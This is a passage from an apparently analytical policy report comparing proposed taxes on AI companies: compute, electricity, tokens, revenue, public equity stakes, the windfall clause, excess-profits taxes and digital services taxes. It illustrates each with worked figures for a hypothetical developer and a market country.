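Electricity is the easiest of these to measure, because data centres have meters. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed an excise on it, and Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon has introduced a bill that specifies a rate of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour for data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Salinas expects her tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies a base of 176 billion kilowatt-hours. If the example company's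 data centres draw 2 gigawatts all year, they use about 17.5 billion kilowatt-hours, and the company owes $175 million, or about 0.4% of its revenue. A meter cannot separate electricity used for AI from electricity used for video streaming or a bank's records, so the tax would also fall on businesses that have little to do with AI.

A tax on chips would be fairly simple too, since customs officers can count them when they cross a border. A 10% charge on $10 billion of chips would raise $1 billion in the year of purchase. Ramzanali's options include an export fee, which would let a chip-exporting country collect money from data centres elsewhere. A market country like Country M would get nothing from either version, because its customers use AI over the internet without importing chips.

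Chip-hours, the hours each chip spends working, are closer to what a company uses but harder to check from outside. Dean and Larsen (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which proposes a way to verify that companies are slowing AI research. Companies would log the chips, hours and purpose of every workload. Dean and Larsen concluded that logs alone would not withstand companies trying to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That might be acceptable for a tax. However, a new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one, so the tax would need a different weight for each type. ALEC's *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, a model law against special AI taxes, defines computing power by speed, memory, data throughput and energy use, but a chip can improve on one of these measures without improving equally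 on the others.

Training operations, the calculations that go into creating a model, are a worse tax base than they first appear. Legislators like to use them as a threshold because, for years, the most capable models generally took the most computing power. But Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations. Many took considerably less, and the totals include the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*. A tax that began at 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the year's models from a leading developer, though it might have covered a few larger ones, possibly including the company's best.

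A tax on training computation would also raise little money. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. A 10% tax on that run would raise $14 million from a company with $40 billion in revenue. A tax on all the company's computing would raise more, because it also uses chips for experiments and for serving customers.

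The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* notes that a compute tax discourages the training that improves models. The tax also raises less revenue as that training becomes more efficient. If a developer learned to train an equally good model with a tenth of the operations, its tax would fall by 90% even if its sales did not change.

Companies can also build data centres abroad. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that if the United States taxes AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere." The Tax Foundation has the same worry about bills to end tax breaks for American data centres. Existing data centres cannot move, but companies can build the next one in another country, and customers will rarely notice. This objection is stronger at higher tax rates. Salinas's tax would add about half a per cent to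 the example company's costs, which is probably too little to justify moving, but a tax heavy enough to slow AI development noticeably could justify it.

### AI revenue

If every country where the example company sells taxed AI revenue at Casar's rate of 3%, the company would pay $1.2 billion. Country M would collect $60 million of that, or 15% of the company's profit there. Osmonbekov reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, told his readers that his company would be willing to pay a 10% token tax. At that rate, Country M would collect $200 million, or half the example company's profit there.

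The company would owe the same amounts in a year when it lost $8 billion. The main advantage for the government is steady revenue that does not depend on where the company reports its profits. The tax could be a serious burden for a young company with high costs. A developer with a 5% margin would lose three-fifths of its profit to a 3% revenue tax, unless it could raise prices.

Revenue is easy to measure when AI is sold separately, but it is often part of another product. If an office software package costs $30 a month with an AI assistant and $20 without, the AI revenue is arguably $10. Once the seller drops the cheaper version, there is no obvious way to divide the price. A company that uses AI to choose which advertisements people see may have no AI revenue. Kelly's bill would reach some of these companies through a separate tax on digital advertising. Several market countries already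 tax such advertising.

A revenue tax can also tax the same tokens twice when one business sells to another. Suppose a developer sells $100 of tokens to a firm that builds them into legal software and sells it for $300. If both sales count as AI revenue, a 3% tax collects $3 from the developer and $9 from the software firm, a total of $12. A large company that did both jobs itself would pay only $9. The tax can therefore favour large companies over the small firms that buy from them, unless businesses can reclaim it as they do with VAT.

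A draft proposal from Senator Ron Wyden, the top Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would tax the gross receipts of American data-centre operators, which are further up the AI supply chain. These operators earn much of the money in AI, so the tax would reach profitable companies. But it would apply to services for customers all over the world, and only the United States would collect it.

### Shares in the companies

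AI companies could also pay tax in stock. Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, the law professors who call the public a co-owner of AI, propose this in *Sharing the Algorithm*, a paper they discussed on the Tax Notes podcast. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger version of the plan in June 2026 as the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

Sanders's bill would apply to any company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI. It covers data centres, AI chips and advanced robots, as well as developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which news reports often describe as its targets. A developer's sales would count if it trained the model with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust every year as training methods improved. Most recent Claude models would have fallen below a threshold of 10²⁶. Companies with other businesses, such as Google,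 would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days.

The company would pay by issuing new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half of it. If it had 100 million shares, it would issue another 100 million. Each existing owner's stake would fall by half, but no cash would leave the company, so the method suits companies without profits. Investors may value an AI developer at hundreds of billions of dollars while it loses money, and a profit tax would then collect nothing. As a shareholder, the fund would benefit from later profits whenever they came. If the company failed, the fund's shares would become worthless, but the tax would not have hastened the failure by taking its cash.

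A seven-member commission within the Treasury would manage the fund. The president would appoint the members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the two houses of Congress, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors of each company as those shares allowed. These directors could put workers' welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of the company's finances. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competing companies, though the fund would own half of each one.

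Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's value on direct payments to Americans and on services such as health care and housing. Sanders estimated the first payments at about $1,000 per person, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. Paying that to roughly 340 million Americans would take $340 billion a year, which is 5% of a $6.8 trillion fund. The fund could not sell its shares, so the cash would have to come from dividends. Because the fund would receive only half of those dividends, the companies would need to pay out about $680 billion a year.

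The example company has the same problem. If investors value it at $400 billion, the fund's half is worth $200 billion, and the 5% rule allows $10 billion of spending a year. But the company's profit after 21% tax is $6.3 billion, so even if it paid out all of it, the fund would receive less than $3.2 billion. In the loss-making year, the fund would probably receive nothing. A public stake can be a good long-term investment, but it is a poor way to pay for next year's unemployment benefits.

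Sanders calls the transfer a one-time tax, but the bill would also apply to shares that a company issues later, including those it gives to staff. If a company worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, sold $10 billion of new shares to investors, it would have to give the fund an equal number. The company would then be worth $110 billion, of which the fund would own $55 billion and the new investors $10 billion. The earlier private owners would have $45 billion, down from $50 billion. Developers that need huge sums for computing power would therefore have a strong reason to borrow instead of issuing shares, or to build less.

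Under the bill, the United States would still treat a company that moved abroad as American if its former shareholders owned more than half of the new foreign parent, or if its managers still ran it from the United States and it did significant business there. The bill makes an exception for companies with substantial operations in their new country. These rules would not stop founders from starting new AI companies in other countries.

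Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a government cannot regulate AI companies neutrally while it owns part of them (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). He adds that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources that their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders answers that AI also comes from a public resource, humanity's collective knowledge. But his bill would pay only Americans, so Country M would receive nothing.

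The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June 2026, and FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists no action since then. The bill had no co-sponsors in late September, according to Roll Call.

### What the AI companies have proposed

Sanders's bill quotes OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of an AI wealth fund. OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in economic growth from AI. Anthropic suggested a similar fund to influence how the industry behaves and to spread the wealth from AI more fairly. Neither passage mentions giving up half the company. Neither company replied when Fortune asked whether it supported the proposed taxes or public ownership.

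OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper also suggested that governments raise taxes on capital gains and corporate income, or explore new taxes related to automated labour. A higher corporate tax would at first fall on companies like Microsoft and Alphabet and cost OpenAI nothing, but OpenAI's investors would pay the higher capital gains taxes.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further by proposing a token tax, which his company would start paying at once. Bloomberg Government found most such proposals vague. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that the extreme inequality he expects from AI justifies "a more robust tax policy". He warned billionaires that they would get a bad version "designed by a mob" if they did not support a good one.

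### Taxing what businesses use to produce

Much of the demand for AI comes from businesses that use it to make other things. The economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government should not tax such inputs, even if it cares a lot about inequality. It can raise the same money with less harm to the economy by taxing what consumers buy.

An insurer, for example, can process a claim with AI for $6 or with a clerk for $10. A $5 tax on the AI raises its cost to $11, so the insurer uses the clerk. The government collects nothing, and each claim uses $4 more of the economy's resources. If the government taxes the insurance policy $5 instead, the insurer uses the AI and the government collects $5, some of which it can spend on helping the clerk.

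Albrecht argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that data centres are capital, and that taxing them discourages the investment that makes AI cheaper and more widely available. He compares it to taxing ladders to protect people who climb trees with their bare hands. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) also opposes a compute tax.

Diamond and Mirrlees assumed that a government can tax every final good and any pure profit, and can use the money to compensate people who lose out. Real governments often fail to do this. If the clerk would otherwise get no help, preserving the job may be better than nothing, though it is an expensive way to help. The argument also changes when the input harms other people. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list pressure on local environments, the displacement of workers and artists, and risks from the rapid development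 of the most advanced systems. Making companies pay for such damage can improve efficiency if the tax falls on the activity that causes it. An electricity tax might do this for power plants' pollution, but only crudely for lost jobs.

Country M has its own reason to depart from the rule. It cannot tax the example company's profit, so taxing purchases by the company's customers may be the only way to get a share of that profit. This works if the company absorbs the tax, but if the company raises its prices instead, the tax mainly makes Country M's own businesses less competitive.

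Economists also disagree about how long the case against taxing capital will last. Taxing machines normally hurts workers, because better tools make them more productive. According to TaxProf Blog, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that advanced robots and AI would undermine this reasoning, and Albrecht replied that it holds until robots have completely taken over.

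Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, use the distinction between inputs and consumption to sort five proposals. They approve of taxes on digital services, on tokens, and on services that robots provide, such as deliveries, as long as final consumers pay the taxes. They reject taxes on owning robots and on computing power, at least for now, and compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek sits unpaid on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no say in the analysis.

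Korinek and Lockwood's token tax would cover consumer chatbots and exempt AI used in factories and research. Steyer's campaign proposed nearly the reverse, a tax on "large-scale corporate AI use" that would leave out consumers. Casar's earlier plan would also have charged corporate users more. Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumer chatbots because they want to raise money without slowing productivity. That tax would do little for a politician who wants to discourage layoffs, since it wouldn't change an employer's choice between workers and AI.

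For raising revenue, Korinek and Lockwood have the better argument, but their tax would have a narrower base. If half the example company's sales in Country M went to businesses, a 3% tax would raise $30 million instead of $60 million. The tax would also closely resemble a slightly higher VAT rate on AI. Governments usually avoid singling out products, partly because uneven consumption taxes can further weaken the incentive to work, which income tax already reduces. Korinek and Lockwood think this concern will fade as work becomes less important to the economy, which would leave governments freer to tax whatever is easiest to monitor.

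Korinek and Lockwood would reconsider taxing capital if AI systems began to run companies by themselves. Such a company might reinvest nearly everything in more data centres and power plants, and so generate few wages, little human consumption and little taxable profit. A government would then have to tax the company's accumulated resources. In the meantime, they see public investment funds as a useful complement to taxes, because the funds' returns grow if AI transforms the economy and stay modest otherwise.

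### Slowing AI down

Some supporters want the tax to slow the replacement of workers, regardless of how much money it raises. In October 2026, a panel at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank discussed special taxes on computing power, energy and AI subscriptions as a way to do this. According to the Thai business newspaper bangkokbiznews (2026), such taxes might soften AI's effect on employment but would also delay the gains in productivity and wages.

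A hypothetical example shows what it could cost to slow automation with a tax. Without the tax, AI replaces 100,000 workers at a steady pace over five years, and the savings to the economy rise to $2 billion a year. With the tax, the change takes ten years. Each year 10,000 workers have to find new jobs instead of 20,000, which gives them a better chance. But the economy saves $10 billion over the decade instead of $15 billion, a loss of $50,000 for each worker replaced. If retraining or income support could help these workers as much for less, the government should pay for that directly rather than tax AI to slow it down.

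The Tax Policy Center notes that a tax that raises a lot of revenue probably does little to slow AI down, because a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI shrinks its own base.

Adrian Brown, who heads the Windfall Trust, told the IMF panel about a scenario in which AI displaces 30% of workers in an OECD country over ten years. Government revenue falls by 3% to 4%, or by about 8% once income that moves abroad is included, so more than half the loss comes from income leaving the country. A country that has AI customers but no data centres or AI companies could not recover any of that income by taxing computing power or shares, but it could recover some by taxing tokens or revenue, because those taxes apply where the customers are.

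| Tax base | How easy it is to measure | Main ways to avoid it | Effect in a loss-making year | Country that collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, fixed charge | Sellers count them, but define them differently | Larger tokens, open-weight models | Tax still due | Customers' country |
| Tokens, share of value | Easy for paid use, uncertain for free use | Open-weight models, low valuations | Tax still due | Customers' country |
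| Chips | Easy at sale or import | Building data centres abroad | Due whenever the company or its suppliers buy chips | Importing or exporting country |
| Chip-hours | Requires company logs and audits | Using data centres abroad, false logs | Tax still due | Data centre's country |
| Training operations | Developer holds the records | More efficient training, training abroad | Due if the company trains models | Country where training takes place |
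| Data-centre electricity | Easy, but includes uses other than AI | Building data centres abroad | Tax still due | Data centre's country |
| AI revenue | Easy for separate products, hard for bundles | Bundling AI with other products | Tax still due | Customers' country |
| Company shares | Easy to count, harder to value before a stock-market listing | Borrowing instead of issuing shares, starting abroad | Company can pay without cash | Home country |

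## The windfall clause and taxes on exceptional profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a contract in which AI developers promise to give away part of their profits if those profits become extremely large relative to the world economy. Signing would be voluntary, but the promise would then be legally binding. The clause would cost a company almost nothing unless it became richer than any company in history, whereas taxes on tokens, chips and revenue apply to AI companies now, whether or not they are profitable. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and OpenAI was among their funders.

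O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to sign before anybody knows which of them will earn such profits, because a company gives up little by promising to share profits it will probably never earn. Signing would be a much greater sacrifice for a company that is about to earn them.

### The schedule

The payment depends on a company's yearly profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. O'Keefe and colleagues offer their schedule only as an illustration. The schedule works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket. The dollar amounts below assume world output of $120 trillion a year, roughly the current level.

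| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| 0%–0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1%–1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1%–10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| 10%–100% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

The example company, with its $8 billion profit, owes nothing. Its profit would have to grow fifteenfold before it owed anything, and 150-fold before the 20% rate applied.

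| Yearly profit | Payment | Payment as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $8 billion (example company) | $0 | 0% |
| $150 billion | $300 million | 0.2% |
| $600 billion | $4.8 billion | 0.8% |
| $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.4 trillion | $250.8 billion | 10.5% |
| $12 trillion | $2.17 trillion | 18.1% |
| $20 trillion | $6.17 trillion | 30.9% |

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues knew of only one company above the first threshold, the oil producer Saudi Aramco, and of none in history that had reached 1%. Several technology companies now earn more than $100 billion a year, so the first threshold is within reach. The 1% rate at that threshold is deliberately low, about what a typical large American company already gives to charity. Small early payments would test the system and make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

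### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues estimated the cost of signing for a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, when they expected world output to be $268 trillion. With those earnings, it would owe $488 billion a year. After adjusting for the 1% chance and discounting at 10% a year, they put the cost in 2019 at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015, Gilead Sciences, gave in cash that year. They discounted by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion, which is still small for a large technology company.

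In return, the company might gain goodwill and recruit more easily. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages, though AI researchers seem unlikely to accept a pay cut of that size. Fear of punitive taxes or nationalisation is a more convincing motive. A company that earned trillions while many people lost their jobs could face either, and a promise to share might prevent this. The mining company Union Minière had a similar worry after it made huge profits on uranium from the Belgian Congo during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

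Directors also need the legal power to sign. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts allow corporate gifts if they are reasonable. To judge this, the courts use as a guide the federal tax rule that lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. On the illustrative schedule, the payment exceeds 10% of profit once profit passes about $2.3 trillion.

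O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors make it. They compare the promise to share options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, soon after investors valued the company at $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them. That would have been absurd pay for running a small company, but the options were worth far less when he received them. They add that in the few modern cases about companies' charitable gifts, no American court has struck one down.

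This reasoning was stronger in 2020 than it is now. If the same $488 billion payments began in ten years and a leading developer had a 5% chance of owing them, the expected cost would be about $100 billion, which directors could hardly describe as routine charity. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, so the promise could cost such a company more than a tenth of its value. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign as their prospects improved.

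### Ways out of the promise

A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars will look for ways to avoid paying. Shifting profit to a subsidiary should not work, because the clause could cover the whole group's profit wherever it arises. A contract is simpler than a tax in this respect, because it does not have to divide the profit among countries.

Reinvestment is harder to deal with. A developer with $1.5 trillion of profit would owe about $71 billion. If it spent another $1.4 trillion on research and training and counted it all as an expense that year, its profit would fall to $100 billion and it would owe nothing. No company would spend $1.4 trillion just to save $71 billion, but one racing its rivals might want to spend it anyway. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing the payment instead on the company's stock-market value, which managers are reluctant to lower, but the company might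 then have to pay in a year without profits.

A company could also refuse to pay and fight in court. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike raised this problem in a 2020 critique, which O'Keefe later posted as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (2022). Leike imagined lawyers drafting the contract on a budget of $10 million, and a company with $11 trillion of profit later spending up to $10 trillion to escape it. He doubted that any legal system had coped with such a mismatch. The imbalance was far smaller in Britain's "McLibel" case, where McDonald's spent several million dollars suing two campaigners who had about £30,000, and the campaigners lost.

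Leike admitted that he had made up the numbers, and they are less extreme under the illustrative schedule. A company with $11 trillion of profit would owe just under $2 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying, and the recipients would have up to $2 trillion to gain by fighting for payment. O'Keefe replied that the contract should name a small number of recipients and make the company pay their legal costs. He would also turn the right to payment into a security that investors could own, which would probably make it easier to enforce.

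Even recipients who win in court may not get much. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student writing about English law, explains that courts normally award damages only for losses that seemed reasonably likely when the parties signed. If the company broke the contract before the windfall arrived, for instance by selling its technology to an innocent buyer, a judge might dismiss the lost payments as speculative. If a company owes $100 billion but has only a 40% chance of having to pay, breaking the contract costs it $40 billion on average, plus legal fees. The student suggests two fixes, neither of them foolproof. The contract could let a panel of experts set the damages, or it could promise shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique.

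All of these replies assume that courts still have power over the company. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company earning a few per cent of world output might bribe or threaten lawmakers and judges. They suggest, among other things, giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the company in court, but they concede that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

### Rivals and recipients

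Investors may prefer a developer that hasn't signed the clause over one with equal prospects that has, because it can offer a higher return. The clause could therefore help the less generous company win. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a company issue new shares with a claim on profits that comes before the clause. This protects new investors but can also weaken the promise. If a startup with 100 shares signs and later issues 300 exempt ones, the clause applies to only a quarter of its profit, and the top rate falls from 50% to 12.5%.

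The problem disappears if all the serious competitors sign, and they might have a reason to. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a race in which firms can move faster by neglecting safety. A clause narrows the gap between winning and losing. When no firm had a clear lead, there was often a clause that would make every firm fully safe and raise every firm's expected payoff. This result depends on the losers benefiting from the money the winner pays out.

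*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that such a clause could intensify competition between AI companies. A chief executive who owns 10% of a company normally has a claim to 10% of its profit. Under a clause that takes half the profit, the chief executive keeps 5% and might also direct the 50% given away to favourite causes, many of them political. Chief executives would then have more reason to want to win the race, and rivals with different politics would be more anxious to prevent that. O'Keefe and colleagues outline independent trusts to receive the money, but the critic expects managers to have a lot of influence over how these are set up. The critic proposes that all companies name the same recipients in advance, which seems right.

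O'Keefe and colleagues want the windfall to do as much good as possible. They also want the people who distribute it to be accountable and accepted by the public, and the terms to be ones companies are willing to sign. They do not settle whether to divide the money equally among states, divide it equally among people, or give priority to poor countries. If the $250.8 billion payment in the table were divided equally among the UN's 193 member states, each would receive $1.3 billion, including states with about 10,000 people. If it were divided equally among everyone on Earth, each person would receive about $30, so a country of 50 million people would get $1.5 billion and one of 10,000 about $300,000.

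### What companies and founders have promised

No AI company is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. The closest equivalent was OpenAI's profit cap. From 2019, OpenAI's first outside investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company.

OpenAI abolished the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received shares worth about $130 billion. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that scrutinised the restructuring, put the Foundation's stake at 26% and pointed out that the Foundation had lost its claim to profits above the cap. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's stake was 27% and that the deal also lifted restrictions on raising capital.

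The Foundation gave up its claim to the value above the profit caps in exchange for a 26% stake, which is worth more to it unless OpenAI becomes extremely successful. If, for illustration, the caps had let investors and staff keep $1 trillion in total, the non-profit would have received nothing from a company worth $852 billion, while a 26% stake is worth about $220 billion. At a value of $10 trillion, the non-profit would have received $9 trillion under the caps, compared with $2.6 trillion from the stake. The Foundation also has a right to more shares if OpenAI reaches a certain valuation, but OpenAI did not disclose how many, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Unless that number is very large, the Foundation would receive much less under the new structure than under the old one if OpenAI made the exceptional profits that the windfall clause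 was designed to share.

The Foundation nevertheless held $140.2 billion of OpenAI shares at the end of 2025, and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.025% of those holdings. The restructuring finished only two months before the year ended, so later years will be a fairer test of its giving.

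Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had personally pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Such a pledge can provide a lot of money, but it covers only what the founders own. If they held a tenth of the company between them, they would give away 8% of its value, and other shareholders would owe nothing. The founders can also choose the causes.

A company's own rules cover all of its shareholders, but the company can change them, as OpenAI did after long negotiations with two state attorneys general. A windfall clause would be harder to undo, because it is a contract and the recipients would have to agree to any change. A law binds even companies that would never have volunteered. Sanders's bill would compel each large AI company to give up half of its shares, whereas President Trump has explored voluntary government stakes, according to the Windfall Trust's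 *Brief #12*.

The Windfall Trust began as a plan by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, for a fund to hold the money. The fund would belong to all of humanity and pay everyone a basic income, starting with the poorest. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate organisation, according to its page on *The Windfall Trust*. The Trust now concentrates on policy. It has published a collection of proposals, which it describes in *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*. In July 2026 it helped bring 46 leaders from AI companies, trade unions and other groups to a workshop in Washington, according to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*. This work may influence governments, but it is far from creating a fund that could receive a company's profits.

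### Windfall taxes on energy companies

Governments could tax exceptional profits without waiting for companies to volunteer. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that a tax has more democratic legitimacy and might be harder for companies to avoid. They preferred to start with a contract because they thought a tax with global distribution was politically infeasible and a national tax would mostly benefit the country that collected it. They would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause. If both applied, a company could owe more than a dollar on an additional dollar of profit. For example, a 50% payment under the clause and a 55% tax on the same pre-tax dollar would total $1.05.

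The European Union introduced a windfall tax in October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices. It applied to companies that earned at least 75% of their turnover from extracting oil, gas or coal or from refining oil. Any taxable profit in 2022 or 2023 that was more than 20% above a company's average for 2018 to 2021 counted as surplus. Member states had to tax this surplus at 33% or more, on top of normal taxes, unless they had an equivalent tax of their own. A company that averaged €1 billion and then made €3 billion would have a surplus of €1.8 billion and owe at least €594 million in windfall tax.

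The European Commission expected the tax to bring in about €25 billion. In December 2022, ExxonMobil's Dutch and German subsidiaries challenged it at the EU's General Court, arguing that the member states' governments had exceeded their powers. EU tax laws normally need every government's consent, but this one passed under an emergency procedure that requires only a large majority. Companies also complained that the tax would discourage investment. The baseline was also open to dispute because it included 2020, when the pandemic depressed oil companies' profits.

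The energy tax had two advantages that an AI tax would lack. Energy companies had a long record of ordinary profits, and their extra profits came from a war they had not planned for when they drilled their wells. Taxing those profits once could not undo that investment, though it might make the companies wary of investing again. AI developers are still investing in the hope of exceptional profits, so a tax on those profits could change how much they spend.

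### A baseline for a young company

Senator Kelly's proposal to tax AI companies' "excess profits" needs a definition of normal profits, but loss-making developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no normal years to use as a baseline.

The EU's formula would treat companies with past losses harshly because it counted a negative average as zero. If the example company had lost money in all four base years and then made its first profit, $8 billion, all of it would count as surplus. A 33% tax would take $2.64 billion, and with the 21% profit tax the company would pay 54% of its profit, even if it had not yet earned back its losses.

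A better baseline would be a normal return on the money invested in the company. If investors had put $40 billion into the example company and the government allowed a 10% return, $4 billion of its $8 billion profit would be normal and the rest would be excess. If they had put in $100 billion, there would be no excess. The government would have to use the money actually invested, not the company's market value. A 10% return on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation is $85 billion a year, but that valuation already reflects the large profits investors expect, so using it would exempt the windfall that the tax is meant to catch.

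The tax could also let companies carry losses forward with interest. If the example company lost $8 billion in each of three years and then earned $8 billion a year, 10% interest would delay the tax until its fifth profitable year. This is fairer to investors, and the tax would fall mostly on companies whose returns exceed what their investors needed. But the tax would raise nothing in the early years, and companies would press for a higher interest rate.

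The windfall clause avoids these calculations by comparing profit with world output. Its weakness as a tax is that it measures a company's size rather than its rate of return. A very large company that earned 5% on its capital could owe money while a smaller one that earned 100% owed nothing. Splitting a company up would also reduce the bill. One company with $1.44 trillion of profit would owe $58.8 billion, but two independent companies with half that profit each would owe a total of $12 billion.

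Country M would get no share of an excess-profits tax under any baseline. The tax is still a tax on profit, so the physical-presence rule would normally apply. Under the EU's formula, the home country would collect the whole $2.64 billion. A windfall clause could send money to Country M even if it had no right to tax the company, but only if the example company became at least fifteen times as profitable and the contract named Country M or its people among the recipients.

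## How digital services taxes work and whether they reach AI

A digital services tax (DST) lets a country tax a foreign technology company that does business there without an office, whether or not the company makes a profit. Several European countries have collected DSTs for more than five years, so there is evidence on how much they raise and who bears the cost. But most DSTs don't cover the subscriptions and model access that AI developers mainly sell.

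### From the list of services to the bill

Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, compared nine DSTs for the IMF and found that most follow the same design. The law lists the services it taxes. Most lists include online advertising and platforms that connect users, such as marketplaces, and some add the sale of user data.

The company then compares its revenue from those services with two thresholds. In most of Europe, it owes nothing unless it earns at least €750 million from them worldwide. It must also earn a minimum amount within the country, which ranges from €3 million in Spain to €25 million in France. Revenue from services not on the list usually doesn't count towards either threshold.

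Next, the company works out how much of the revenue comes from users in the country. For advertising, this depends on where the viewer is, which the company can estimate from internet addresses or location data. If a business in Country A pays a platform in Country B for advertisements that people in Country C see, Country C collects the tax. For marketplaces, it depends on where the buyer or seller is. If a platform has no reliable records, some countries let it use a formula, such as the country's share of its users.

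Finally, the company multiplies that revenue by the tax rate, usually 2% to 5%, without deducting costs. In the United Kingdom the first £25 million is exempt, so a company with £26 million of British revenue pays 2% of £1 million, or £20,000. France has no such exemption, so a company with €26 million of French revenue pays 3% of the whole amount, or €780,000.

Companies calculate and pay the tax themselves, and governments have found it easy to run. According to the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025), the British tax cost £6.3 million to set up, and officials have found no avoidance or fraud. Transfer prices matter little because the tax applies to what outside customers pay.

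Governments charge digital services taxes (DSTs) on revenue partly because tax treaties mostly restrict taxes on income. A company owes a DST regardless of its profit and cannot subtract it from its profit tax bill, so governments treat the tax as outside the treaties. The distinction is more legal than economic, since the stated aim was to get some tax from foreign companies' earnings in the local market.

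### What a loss-making company owes

If Country M's DST covered everything the example company sells, a 3% rate would raise $60 million, the same as a 3% tax on AI revenue and equal to 15% of the company's profit there. The home country would probably give no credit for the DST, but companies can generally deduct it as a business expense. At a 21% tax rate, the deduction would cut the company's tax at home by $12.6 million, so the home country would in effect fund about a fifth of the DST. The company would bear the remaining $47.4 million unless it raised its prices.

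In the year the company loses $8 billion, it still owes Country M $60 million, and the deduction saves it nothing that year. An AI developer that spends more than it earns has to pay a DST with money from investors or lenders. A 3% tax on all of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would have cost it about $490 million. A company with such large computing commitments could probably pay that, but if it later failed, it would have paid the tax without ever making a profit.

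The United Kingdom is an exception because the *Finance Act 2020* lets a company choose to pay a rate equal to 0.8 times its operating margin on the service. At a margin of 2.5% this comes to the normal 2%, so the option only helps companies with lower margins. *DST01200*, a page in the manual of the British tax authority, HMRC, confirms that a company owes nothing on a loss-making service. If Country M copied the British rules and covered all AI sales, it would collect about $39 million from the example company in the profitable year and nothing in the loss-making one.

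The British option is fairer to young companies, but it has some of the difficulties of a profit tax. A company can deduct only the expenses of earning its British revenue. An AI developer would have to show how much of a model's training cost is attributable to British users, and officials could dispute the figure. Linking the charge to margins also makes it look more like the income taxes that treaties restrict.

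### What the taxes raise

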